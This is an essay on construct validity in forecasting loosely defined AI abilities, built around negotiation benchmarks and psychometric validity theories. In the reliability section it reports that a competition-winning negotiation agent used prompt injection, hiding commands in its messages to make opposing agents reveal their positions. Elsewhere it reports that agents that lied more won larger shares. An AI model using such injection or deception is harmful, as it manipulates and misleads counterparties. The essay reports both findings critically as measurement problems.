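# Construct validity in forecasts of loosely defined AI abilities

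## From a loosely defined ability to a test score and a forecast

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of an attribute that can't be observed directly. Psychologists coined the term in the 1950s for tests of attributes such as intelligence and personality. Construct validity has since become a problem for people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI), because many of the abilities they most want to forecast, such as humor, persuasiveness and planning, can't be observed directly either. People have to infer these abilities from evidence such as jokes and their ratings, test results, and occasional impressive performances.

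Two people who disagree about the sentence "by 2030 AI will be a good negotiator" could not settle a bet on it, because it leaves open which AI system counts, what the system negotiates over, and against whom. "Good" might mean better than a typical shopper or better than a professional buyer. Suppose that in 2030 the best system gets excellent prices from suppliers, who then refuse to deal with it again. One bettor would claim to have won because of the prices, the other because of the lost suppliers, and both would be reading the sentence correctly. Anyone building a test of negotiating ability would have to settle the same points before writing the first task.

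### The basic terms

An *ability*, which many writers call a "capability", is what a system can do across a range of situations, as opposed to its score on one test. The two can differ in people too. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026), an essay on AI safety tests, mentions people who pass a driving exam and still drive badly. Negotiating skill is an ability, and it is also a *construct*, an attribute that people infer from behavior because they cannot observe it directly.

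Turning a construct into a number requires choosing a concrete task and a scoring rule to stand for it. That choice is an *operationalization*, and different choices produce different kinds of evidence. In an example from Batalis, a teacher can ask a student to name the capital of Laos, or to pick it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Both tasks operationalize knowledge of geography, but a student who has never heard of Vientiane can pass the multiple-choice version by elimination.

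A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A *demonstration* is a single striking performance offered as evidence of an ability. In *Project Deal* (2026), for example, Anthropic let agents running its Claude models buy and sell the belongings of 69 employees, with no human stepping in once the bargaining began. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods. This is solid evidence that AI agents can trade items such as snowboards and ping-pong balls among friendly colleagues, but the number of deals doesn't measure how well the agents bargain.

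A *proxy* is a measurable event or score that people use in place of the ability they care about. Customer satisfaction is an obvious proxy for an agent's bargaining skill. Anthropic could test this proxy because it had secretly given some employees a weaker model in parallel runs. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. But employees rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had the weaker model in one of these runs and the stronger model in the other, 11 preferred the weaker model's results. The sample is small and the participants volunteered, but a forecaster who looked only at satisfaction would have missed the difference in skill.

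*Resolution criteria* are the written rules for deciding the outcome of a forecasting question. For the negotiator, they might require that before the end of 2030 an AI system win an average of more than half of the available gains across at least 200 price negotiations with professional buyers. People could bet on that result, and the question of construct validity is whether they would also be betting on AI being a good negotiator.

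### Four levels between an idea and a score

Political scientists had the same difficulty with democracy, which no instrument can observe. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, divided measurement into four levels. The first is the *background concept*, the loose collection of meanings that people attach to a word. A researcher chooses among those meanings and writes an explicit definition, the *systematized concept*. The researcher then develops *indicators*, which can be any systematic scoring procedure, and applies them to cases to produce *scores*. On this account, a measurement is valid when the scores meaningfully capture the ideas in the systematized concept.

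The reference to the explicit definition matters, as Adcock and Collier illustrate with Mexico before 2000, the year the long-dominant party first gave up power after losing a presidential election. Suppose an index gives the Mexico of that period 5 out of 10 for democracy, and a critic objects. The critic may think the index misapplies its own definition, which is a complaint about measurement that better data can settle. Or the critic may think the definition is too narrow, perhaps because it leaves out social and economic outcomes. Data can't settle that objection, because it is about what "democracy" ought to mean.

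Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted the scheme to AI. They call the indicators *measurement instruments* and the scores *measurements*, and otherwise keep the structure. A political scientist often starts from a given set of cases, such as the world's countries, whereas an AI evaluator usually has to decide which situations matter and how to sample them. Their main criticism is that machine-learning researchers tend to jump from the background concept straight to the instrument, which leaves it unclear exactly what the instrument measures. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) offers some evidence for this, citing a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half rested on a contested definition or on none. A related paper, *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024), uses the term "slippage" for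 what goes wrong between one level and the next.

### The negotiator at each level

The background concept of a good negotiator includes getting a good price, spotting trades that help both sides, leaving the other party willing to come back, and walking away from a bad offer. Some people would add honesty. The main danger at this level is that people assume they all mean the same thing.

Researchers who do define negotiating ability define it differently. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson et al., 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. It evaluates the agents on the value each claimed for itself, the value both sides created together, the impression left on the counterpart, and the number of turns it took to agree. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui et al., 2026), a benchmark that borrows its scenarios from business-school courses, focuses on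 value created and value claimed, and defines both exactly. If party *i* values a deal at *u*ᵢ and would get *b*ᵢ by walking away, its surplus is *s*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ. The sum of the two surpluses is the "pie", *P* = *s*₁ + *s*₂, which measures value creation. Each party's share, *s*ᵢ/*P*, measures value claiming.

The definition also has to specify the kind of negotiation. When Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, negotiate the price of a property with trained business students, it took 60.3% of the value being divided. In a job negotiation with several issues, it took 46.2%, which was not statistically distinguishable from an even split. The two results are not cleanly comparable, because the students had been coached on multi-issue bargaining just before the job negotiation. So these results support "better than trained students" only for the price negotiation. A definition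 can also leave out something people care about, such as honesty. In matches between AI models, agents that lied more than their opponents tended to take a slightly larger share, so lying can raise the score if good negotiating is defined as taking a large share.

Even with a clear definition, the instrument may pick up the wrong thing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, had 13 language models bargain over a single price against the same simulated opponent, 1,800 times each. Many earlier tests had relied on the deal rate, the proportion of negotiations that end in agreement. Zhang and colleagues also computed how much of the available surplus each model won. If a buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60, there is $40 to divide. A buyer who settles at $70 wins 0.75 of it, and a buyer who settles at $95 wins 0.125, yet both have closed a deal. A selection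 of the results, counting only the negotiations in which a deal was possible:

| Agent | Deals closed | Share of surplus won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.694 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.606 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.522 |
| Fixed rule: give up 30% of the remaining room with each offer | 99.9% | 0.387 |
| GPT-4o-mini (an older, small model) | 52.2% | 0.189 |

The fixed rule makes no inferences about its opponent, yet it closes deals as often as the best model. Deal rate can identify a very weak negotiator like GPT-4o-mini, but it cannot distinguish among the others.

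A test can also be narrower than it looks. In 2024 Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues published a benchmark in which six parties with different interests negotiate over five issues. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, tried to replicate it and noticed that all five supplied games were about construction projects, as were all ten new games they generated with the benchmark's own prompt.

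Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found two bugs in the benchmark's code that affected its scores. When the lead party failed to make a valid final proposal, the code substituted its last valid one, which inflated the results. The code also exposed a model's private notes whenever the model omitted a formatting tag, and the benchmark recorded this as a leak of secrets. They do not think these bugs overturn the original findings, though the bugs could mislead someone who tests weaker models. The effect of the set-up seems more serious. Across sixteen versions of the prompt, GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65%, while that of Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese open model, stayed between 80% and 95%. The choice of game mattered too. Mistral-Small succeeded in 80% of runs in the basic game and 0% in another, while GPT-4o mini succeeded in 55% of runs in both. Each figure rests on only 20 runs, so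 chance could plausibly explain the gap between the two models in the basic game, but hardly the gap in the other.

Researchers can also work back up the levels, using scores to revise a definition. Adcock and Collier describe how some Latin American countries earned high democracy scores for their elections while their armies kept control of whole areas of policy. Scholars responded by adding to the definition of democracy that an elected government must have real power to govern. The definition of AI negotiation ability may also need amending, as the winner on one measure in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition suggests.

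### Reliability, validity and forecast accuracy

A measurement is *reliable* if repeating it gives much the same result. Adcock and Collier associate reliability with random error and validity with systematic error, the kind that pushes scores in a consistent direction however often one repeats the test. (Some methodologists also refuse to call a score valid if it contains a lot of random error.)

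To find out how many negotiations a reliable result would need, Vaccaro and colleagues used data from a preliminary round to simulate the competition 1,000 times at each of several sizes. With 100 to 200 negotiations per agent, the same agent typically won at least 95% of the time. They ran the final at the upper end of that range, with about 120,000 negotiations in all, so luck is unlikely to explain which agent came top in claiming value. That agent had used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages to make opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions. Every agent in the competition ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so the trick had to work on only one kind of opponent. More rounds would have confirmed the ranking, but they would not have shown whether the agent could bargain with a person or a better-defended system.

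The problem did show up under the competition's broader definition, since opposing agents' ratings put this agent in the bottom 4th percentile for the impression it left. Some people might want to amend the definition of value claiming to exclude hijacking the other side's software, while others might reply that hijacking is part of negotiating in a market full of AI agents. They would be disagreeing about the concept, as in the dispute over what democracy includes.

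Forecast accuracy is a separate matter of how well stated probabilities match what happens. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Suppose that in 2024 a forecaster gave a 90% chance that by mid-2026 most leading models would close over 95% of the feasible deals in a test like Zhang and colleagues'. If that happened, the forecaster's score would be (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, which is nearly perfect. But given what the fixed rule achieved, this would not be a successful forecast of negotiating skill. A forecaster could also choose an excellent measure of negotiating skill and get the date wrong by five years. A good track record is therefore a reason to trust someone's probabilities, but it doesn't show whether the questions were about the right ability.

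### Two possible errors and their costs

Anyone who reads a score as evidence of an ability can credit a system with an ability it lacks or miss one it has. Relying on deal rate risks the first error. A forecaster who saw deal rates above 99% might predict that companies would soon hand their purchasing to AI, and be wrong because the agents gave away too much. A regulator who makes this error might approve a system for work it does badly, or devote scarce attention to a danger that does not yet exist. Branford and Kraft list buyers, regulators and journalists among the people who rely on scores, and note that the European Union's AI Act requires benchmarking of accuracy and robustness for high-risk systems.

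Testers often miss an ability because of weak *elicitation*, the prompting, tools and effort they use to draw out a system's best performance. In one of Zhu and colleagues' job negotiations, pairs of business students achieved on average 87% of the maximum joint value. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80%, which was significantly worse. The researchers then added software that prompted the same model to keep track of the other side's preferences and plan each round. Its result rose to 90%, not significantly different from the students'. A forecaster who had only the 80% figure would have predicted that human-level performance on this task was still to come, when the model could already reach it. A regulator who makes this mistake leaves people without protection, and those people may not report the problem themselves. In Anthropic's market, employees with weaker agents did not notice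 that they were getting worse deals.

Reducing one error tends to increase the other. If a regulator requires success across many kinds of negotiation before accepting that a system is a good negotiator, it will less often credit a system with an ability it lacks, but more often recognize a real ability late. A strict standard therefore makes more sense for a company that wants to let a system sign contracts than for an official watching for systems that could talk people out of their savings, because late recognition is the worse mistake for the official.

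## What it takes for a test to be valid

A company deciding whether to let an AI system sign contracts needs to know what would count as evidence that a test of negotiating skill is valid. Psychologists have proposed several standards since the 1950s. Some psychologists check whether the test relates to other things in the ways that a theory of the ability predicts. Others examine each step of the reasoning that leads from the score to a decision based on it. A group of Dutch psychologists holds that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and causes the scores. The disagreement matters to a forecaster because the same benchmark result can meet one of these standards and fail another.

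### When no criterion is good enough

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what testers should investigate before publishing a test. It distinguished four types of validation. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained them in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), a paper psychologists still argue about.

In *predictive* validation, a tester compares scores with something that happens later. An employer may not care whether applicants can manipulate blocks, but will use a block test if the scores predict good work. In *concurrent* validation, the tester compares scores with something measured at about the same time, for instance to find out whether a multiple-choice spelling test can replace dictation. Both methods need a *criterion*, an outside measure that the tester accepts as the standard. In *content* validation,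 the tester defines a universe of tasks, such as all the words on a school's spelling list, and draws a systematic sample from it. *Construct* validation, the committee's main innovation, is for attributes such as anxiety, for which no criterion or universe of tasks seems fully adequate.

Cronbach and Meehl illustrate an inadequate criterion with a psychologist who suspects that patients who count the dots in a certain test figure are compulsively rigid, and who checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient does not count the dots, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid. The patient was rather easygoing, but he leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter, and that decided the rating. Straightening a blotter is no better a sign of rigidity than counting dots, so there is little reason to judge the test by the psychiatrist's ratings. The psychologist could check the psychiatrist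 against some better authority, but would then have to check that authority too. A forecaster who asks a panel of experts whether an AI system negotiates well has the same problem, because the panel's impressions are also fallible evidence.

### The case for test X

To show what a tester can do without a trusted criterion, Cronbach and Meehl invented a "test X". Suppose that its scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect straight-line relation, and 0 is none.) Anyone who only wants to predict sweating can stop there. But if someone says that test X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat at the news as well. The tester then gathers more results:

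| What the tester compares with test X | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Palm sweating at news of a failed exam | .50 |
| Fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the person is | .45 |
| Loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shocks | .55 |
| Score on the Taylor Anxiety Scale, an existing test | .68 |
| Social class, career aims and values | negligible |

Ambition should correlate with career aims and values, so the negligible correlations make that explanation unlikely. Average scores also follow a sensible order across diagnostic groups: patients with anxiety, patients with depression, people considered normal, and people with psychopathic personalities. No single positive correlation would be convincing, but together they are, because electric shocks, friends' opinions and questionnaires have little in common except their connection with anxiety.

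Cronbach and Meehl thought data could sometimes set limits on a test's construct validity, but they did not expect a single number to sum it up. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation two measures have in common. Suppose researchers define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least .40² = 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity test's scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with success at a laboratory puzzle that calls for some creativity, a tentative lower bound for the relevant share is .60² = 36%. Creativity would then account for between 36% and 84% of the variation, though the lower figure could still be too high, because the test and the puzzle might share something other than creativity.

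### The nomological network

The claim about test X depends on a theory of anxiety, however rough. Cronbach and Meehl call such a theory a *nomological network*, the set of expected relations between a construct, other constructs and observable behavior. Some of these relations must involve things people can observe, or no result could count against the network. On their view, the network also gives the construct its meaning. A psychologist explains what anxiety is by setting out the laws in which it occurs. While many of those laws remain unknown, the meaning of "anxiety" stays somewhat vague.

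A network of claims about negotiating skill might include that skilled negotiators gain more when they have time to learn the other side's priorities, that their skill carries over from buying cars to discussing job offers, and that it has little to do with the length of their messages. If agents could raise their benchmark scores just by writing longer messages, this would count against the benchmark's validity.

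People who use different networks can disagree about a test while agreeing on all the data. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it does not. The critics of democracy scores whom Adcock and Collier discuss disagreed in the same way.

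A single network can cover very different findings, as one personality scale shows. Psychologists developed the "psychopathic deviate" scale of the MMPI, a widely used questionnaire, by studying hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Later researchers found high scores among professional actors and among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, and found that high scores predicted dropping out of high school. Cronbach and Meehl argue that any clinician who knew the scale would have guessed these results, and that success with such different groups is better evidence than repeated success with similar ones. Their argument holds if the clinicians make their predictions before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to find something deviant about almost any group.

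When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the network may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. Researchers can revise the network, for example by dividing anxiety into several types. But Cronbach and Meehl then require new data, because a revised network will naturally fit the results that prompted the revision.

### How a measure can overrule its criterion

Sometimes a test is first validated against a criterion and later comes to be trusted more than that criterion. Cronbach and Meehl's example is the thermometer. People first judged heat by touch. The expansion of mercury does not look much like hotness, but it turned out to match what people felt, and observers agreed well about the readings. People also used the thermometer to find regularities they could not detect by touch. Samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and the pressure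 of a gas rose almost linearly with the reading. By the time the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands, people trusted a working thermometer over touch.

Cronbach and Meehl see the same development in intelligence testing. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 but three teachers called the child stupid, psychologists would believe the test and ask what had misled the teachers or held the child back. The comparison is a little generous to the test, since intelligence testing had no theory behind it as successful as kinetic theory.

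A disagreement between an AI benchmark and human judges does not automatically count against the benchmark. In Anthropic's market, prices clearly showed a difference between the stronger and weaker agents that the employees' fairness ratings did not reflect. This justifies trusting prices over ratings on who got the better price, but not on whether the other party would want to deal with the agent again.

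### Messick's unified view

A tester could choose whichever type of validation was easiest. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service objected to dividing validity into separate and substitutable types. He wanted a single, broader notion of construct validity, in which evidence about a test's content, or about what it predicts, is part of the evidence about what its scores mean. He also included in construct validity the values implied by an interpretation of the scores and the social consequences of using them.

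Hathcoat (2013) explains in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment* that Messick treated validity as a property of the interpretations and uses of scores, so the same scores can support one conclusion but not another. Cronbach and Meehl had already written that one validates "only a principle for making inferences".

Messick named two general threats to the meaning of a score. *Construct underrepresentation* is a test's failure to cover important parts of the construct. The negotiation benchmark whose games were all about construction projects is open to this criticism. *Construct-irrelevant variance* is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. Cronbach and Meehl had already described examples without using the term. In one, scores on a test of interpreting data depended heavily on how readily people answered "probably true" rather than "certainly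 true".

Broadening a test to cover more of an ability can also make it measure unrelated skills. Suppose a benchmark's designers add long email exchanges with angry suppliers to a negotiation test that used to cover only simple price offers. The new test covers more of what negotiators do, but it also favors systems that handle long documents well. Whether that skill is part of negotiating depends on how the designers define the ability, so no statistic can settle it.

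Including social consequences is more controversial. If companies adopt a negotiation benchmark and developers respond by building agents that bully small suppliers, on Messick's view this bears on the validity of using the benchmark that way. Shepard (2016) also thinks a validity framework can cover a test's intended and unintended effects. Critics answer that the bullying, however bad, doesn't change what the benchmark measures. Hathcoat reports a more practical complaint, that the unified view leaves testers unsure where to start collecting evidence and when to stop.

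### Kane's chain of inferences

Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, dealt with that complaint by asking testers to write out the argument that leads from a test performance to a decision, then look for evidence where the argument is weakest. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* (2015), a guide for medical educators, divides Kane's argument into four inferences: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and implications, which include the final decision.

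Suppose a benchmark has AI agents buy office supplies in 200 simulated price negotiations. Each agent's score is the average share of the available surplus that it wins, and the best agent scores 0.70. A company that makes 500 purchases a month, at about $2,000 each, is considering letting that agent handle them alone.

*Scoring* turns what the agent did into a number. The company can recalculate some results by hand and check the code for bugs like those Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found.

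*Generalization* is the inference from the score to how the agent would do in other negotiations of the same kind. Suppose the agent's share varies from game to game with a standard deviation of 0.30. The standard error of the average is then 0.30/√200, or about 0.02, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.66 to 0.74. This interval only covers new games against the same simulated seller with the same instructions. If the average drops to 0.50 when someone rewords the instructions, the inference fails even though the original calculation was correct.

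*Extrapolation* is the inference from performance on the test to performance in the real world. Real suppliers remember how a buyer treated them, hide defects and offer discounts that nobody programmed. The company could let the agent negotiate with a sample of real suppliers, have its own staff handle a similar sample, and compare the results. Most of the doubt about this benchmark probably concerns extrapolation, so Kane would want most of the evidence to address it.

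The *decision* can still be wrong when everything before it is right. Suppose the agent does save 3% on the company's $1 million of monthly purchases, or $30,000, but on average one of the 500 contracts it negotiates each month contains a clause that it overlooks and that costs the company $50,000. The company then loses an average of $20,000 a month by using the agent, even though the agent negotiates well. Having a person read every contract before signing would let the company save money overall, provided that this catches the bad clauses and costs less than $60 a contract.

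More ambitious conclusions need more evidence. A forecast that the best agent will score above 0.80 by 2028 requires only that the benchmark's operators record the scores correctly. A forecast that companies will hand over their purchasing requires all four inferences in the argument to be sound. Even if each had a 90% chance of being sound, independently of the others, the chance that all four were sound would be only 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

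### Does the attribute have to exist?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) thought that the theory of validity had become far too complicated. In *The Concept of Validity*, they proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer is a valid measure of temperature because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury expand or contract. Validity in this sense doesn't depend on what anyone knows about the test. As Hathcoat notes, a test could be valid without any supporting evidence, or invalid despite a great deal of it.

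They mainly argue against the idea that a network of correlations can make a test valid. They say networks in psychology are too loose for that. If intelligence is whatever correlates with more general knowledge and less crime, then many other attributes, such as self-discipline, could fit the description equally well. Psychology doesn't have theories tight enough to single out one attribute, though physics may.

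Correlations also lack a direction. Height and weight correlate at about .80, but a bathroom scale does not measure height. A perfect ruler gives the same reading for every rod in a set of equal length, so its readings don't correlate with anything, yet it still measures length. Similarly, if a group of AI models had the same level of ability, a good benchmark would give them all the same score, and their scores would not correlate with anything else.

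*The end of construct validity* (Borsboom et al., 2009) adds a historical argument. Early chemists believed that burning things released a substance called phlogiston, and they interpreted some of their results as measurements of it. If validity is the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, then those interpretations were valid at the time and became invalid when chemists gave up the theory. That seems absurd, since phlogiston never existed.

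Defenders of the older accounts have reasonable replies. A network for height would include not only a correlation with weight but also the fact that a large meal leaves height unchanged, so a bathroom scale would fail as a measure of height. Cronbach and Meehl also recommended more than correlations, including experiments that deliberately change the attribute and observation of how people arrive at their answers. As for phlogiston, followers of Messick or Kane can say that they are describing when a conclusion is justified, and that people are sometimes justified in believing something false. This last reply works only if "valid" means something weaker than most people expect, so that part of the dispute is about the meaning of the word.

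The causal account is weaker on method. Hathcoat observes that Borsboom has given few details of how to establish that an attribute causes the scores. A statistical model with one underlying cause may fit the data well, but other models may fit equally well. Borsboom and colleagues want researchers to study how the attribute affects the scores, and their best example is a task in which children predict which way a balance will tip. Psychologists have theories about the strategies children use at different ages. A child who only compares the number of weights on each side can go wrong when the smaller number hangs further from the center. Researchers can design problems on which a given strategy should fail, then check whether children's errors follow the expected patterns.

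Few tests of AI abilities start from a theory of that kind, but AI researchers have an advantage over psychologists because they can alter the system and run it again. For example, Zhu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 software for tracking preferences and planning, which raised its score in a job negotiation. This is causal evidence that the score responds to something good negotiators do. The evidence would be better if the researchers had added the tracking and the planning separately.

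### An ability that may not be one thing

All of these accounts have trouble when one word covers several abilities. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who builds an intelligence test from seven parts. Scores on vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and recognizing similarities correlate with each other. Scores on reaction time, dividing a line in half and telling two nearby touches on the skin apart are unrelated to the rest, so the psychologist drops those three parts and decides that intelligence is skill with words. But the remaining four then turn out to correlate strongly with scores on a colored-block puzzle that the tester explains entirely in mime, and the psychologist has to reconsider what the four have in common.

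Negotiating skill may likewise consist of two separate abilities, getting a large share for oneself and finding trades that benefit both sides. GPT-5 did better in Zhu and colleagues' price negotiation than in their job negotiation, which is compatible with this. If many more tests showed no relation between the two abilities across AI systems, Cronbach and Meehl would allow researchers to split the concept and test the new version on fresh data. Under Messick's approach, researchers would ask whether a score for the first ability alone leaves out part of what people mean by negotiating. For Kane, an average of the two scores might still be useful to a company if the benchmark mixes the two kinds of negotiation in about the same proportions as the company's own purchases.

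Under Borsboom and colleagues' definition, which is the strictest, no test of an ability can be valid if no single attribute lies behind the scores, although separate tests of the two skills might be. Some researchers suspect that even depression is like this. They think its symptoms cause one another, as when insomnia leads to fatigue, with no underlying condition that produces them all. A depression questionnaire could then be useful to a doctor without measuring any one thing.

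Hathcoat points out that extraversion may explain differences between people without being a force at work inside any one of them. Similarly, a single factor might summarize which AI models do better on a set of negotiation tests, perhaps because their developers used more computing power, even if no model contained anything that deserved to be called "negotiating skill".

A forecaster should find out whether the parts of such an attribute are correlated, but doesn't have to decide whether the attribute exists. If the parts are correlated, a forecast about any of them is informative about the rest. If not, "good at negotiating" has no single arrival date, and it is better to forecast the parts separately.

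### Networks for language models

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that AI researchers should return to Cronbach and Meehl's account of validity. Freiesleben thinks the causal account is too demanding for language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, as opposed to behaving as good reasoners do. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as adding numbers or recalling where Paris is. Kane's account avoids this problem, but Freiesleben finds that it does little to clarify what "reasoning" means.

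Freiesleben would have researchers draw up a network before they write any test questions, whereas many of the 445 benchmarks in the review that Branford and Kraft cite lacked even an agreed definition. For reasoning, he borrows the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and a general factor at the top. The researchers then build a benchmark for each narrow task that belongs to reasoning, such as continuing a sequence or solving a syllogism, and take a weighted average of the results. Next they check whether many models' reasoning scores relate to other scores as the theory predicts. In his example, reasoning should go with working memory and have little to do with emotional intelligence. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned comparisons of this kind into a formal method in 1959. If the results don't fit, the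 researchers must revise either the benchmarks or the network, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

Freiesleben also answers the objection that networks are too loose. He says psychologists can't easily test the same people on dozens of constructs, but it is easy to run a model on one more benchmark. This is a partial answer, because more data narrow down what a test measures only if the theory predicts in advance which relations should be weak. There are also far fewer language models than people, and many of the models are closely related.

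The choice of a human theory is the most debatable part of the proposal. Freiesleben defends it by arguing that people who read that a model can "reason" will expect of it what they would expect of a human reasoner. Some studies suggest that models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. If so, either the reasoning benchmark is misleading or reasoning in these models does not depend on working memory as it does in people. Accepting the second explanation changes the meaning of "reasoning". A forecaster who bets that AI will "reason like an expert" therefore needs to know whether the question's author also expects an expert's working memory.

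### The theory behind an average score

Jo and Wilson (2026) make a related argument in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, first posted in 2025. They argue that anyone who reports a score as a measure of ability already relies on a theory of how ability produces answers, and should state that theory.

Most benchmarks report the percentage of correct answers, which fits *classical test theory*. In this theory an observed score φ is the sum of a true score θ and a random error ε:

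φ = θ + ε

Classical test theory defines the true score as the average score a system would get over many repetitions of the test. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, in *Validity and Truth* (2003), pointed out the awkward consequence that every test is a perfectly valid measure of its own true score. A benchmark average is therefore open to criticism when someone presents it as a measure of "reasoning", but not when they present it only as an estimate of performance on similar questions.

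*Item response theory*, which psychologists also use for adaptive exams, takes the difficulty of each question into account. In a simple version, a system with ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

Suppose one system gets half the answers right on questions of difficulty 0, and another gets half right on questions of difficulty 2. Their accuracy is the same, but the model assigns them abilities of 0 and 2, and predicts that the second would get about 88% of the questions of difficulty 0 right. Other theories replace the single ability with a list of skills and specify which skills each question requires.

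Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the answers of seven small open models on eight tasks, using several wordings of each question. Classical test theory and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one Qwen model had the same accuracy on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, and item response theory gave it a higher ability on the word task because those questions were harder. The skill-based theories disagreed more seriously. One attributed poor movie recommendations to weak social reasoning because it included no other skill that could explain them. When the researchers applied a theory that also included world knowledge to the same answers, the estimates of social reasoning rose markedly. The answers don't show which list of skills is correct, so the looseness that Borsboom complained of is present here too.

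They also doubt that theories made for people will fit AI without changes. Psychologists usually treat a person's slips as random errors that cancel out over a long test. A language model's errors can depend systematically on the wording of a question, the settings and the earlier conversation. If every question comes in only one wording, a longer test may not remove the bias. Jo and Wilson use several wordings and assume that the effects of wording average out to zero. The assumption is reasonable, but they cannot check it because nobody knows all the ways people would naturally ask each question.

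Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which researchers state what a higher score means, what skills the tasks involve, which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed, and whether another plausible theory would change the conclusions. One objection is that engineers only need quick, standard numbers to guide their work. Jo and Wilson accept such uses, but note that other people later quote the same numbers as evidence of scientific progress.

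A benchmark can predict results that matter, such as failures after release, without a theory of the ability, as long as conditions stay the same. Cronbach and Meehl argued that a theory is needed when conditions change. Someone can use test X to predict sweaty palms without mentioning anxiety, but a counselor has to predict what people will do in situations where nobody has tried the test, so the counselor needs to know what it measures. AI forecasters are usually in the counselor's position, since they want to know how future systems will perform at work that no system has yet done.

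## Tasks once thought to prove intelligence

For much of the history of AI, researchers hoped to find a single task that only an intelligent machine could do. Chess was the first popular choice. Later candidates were passing for a human in conversation, working out what a pronoun refers to, and solving unfamiliar visual puzzles. Machines can now do all four, but people still disagree about how much this proves about their intelligence.

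### From task to ability

Supporters of a "decisive" task all rely on the same argument:

1. Doing task T takes ability A.
2. This machine does T.
3. So this machine has A.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The usual weak point is the claim that T requires A, because the evidence for it comes from people. Someone who can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head has exceptional memory and concentration, but a pocket calculator gets the same answer without either. The claim holds for people because they all do arithmetic with similar brains, which are slow at it and can hold only a few items in memory at once. A machine has different limits and may do the task another way.

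Bayes' theorem shows how much depends on this. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a machine has A, and that a machine with A would pass the test 95% of the time. If machines without A passed as rarely as people without it, say 1% of the time, then a pass would raise the forecaster's probability to

0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 91%

But if machines without A passed 60% of the time, a pass would raise the probability that a machine has A to only about 15%. Testing more people can't determine which figure is right.

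The claim that the machine does T may also be false. The system's training data may have included the answers, or programmers may have built the solution into the software around it.

### Chess

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavor. They acknowledged that a machine might instead play excellent chess in a way nothing like a person's, just as a wheel works differently from a leg, and so teach people little about human thought. But they saw no sign of such a machine.

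In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Such a program might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. It examined up to 200 million positions a second on custom chips and rated them with a formula that its builders had tuned with the help of grandmasters. It could not play checkers or discuss poetry. Deep Blue played well by methods quite unlike a human's, a possibility that Newell, Shaw and Simon had raised in 1958.

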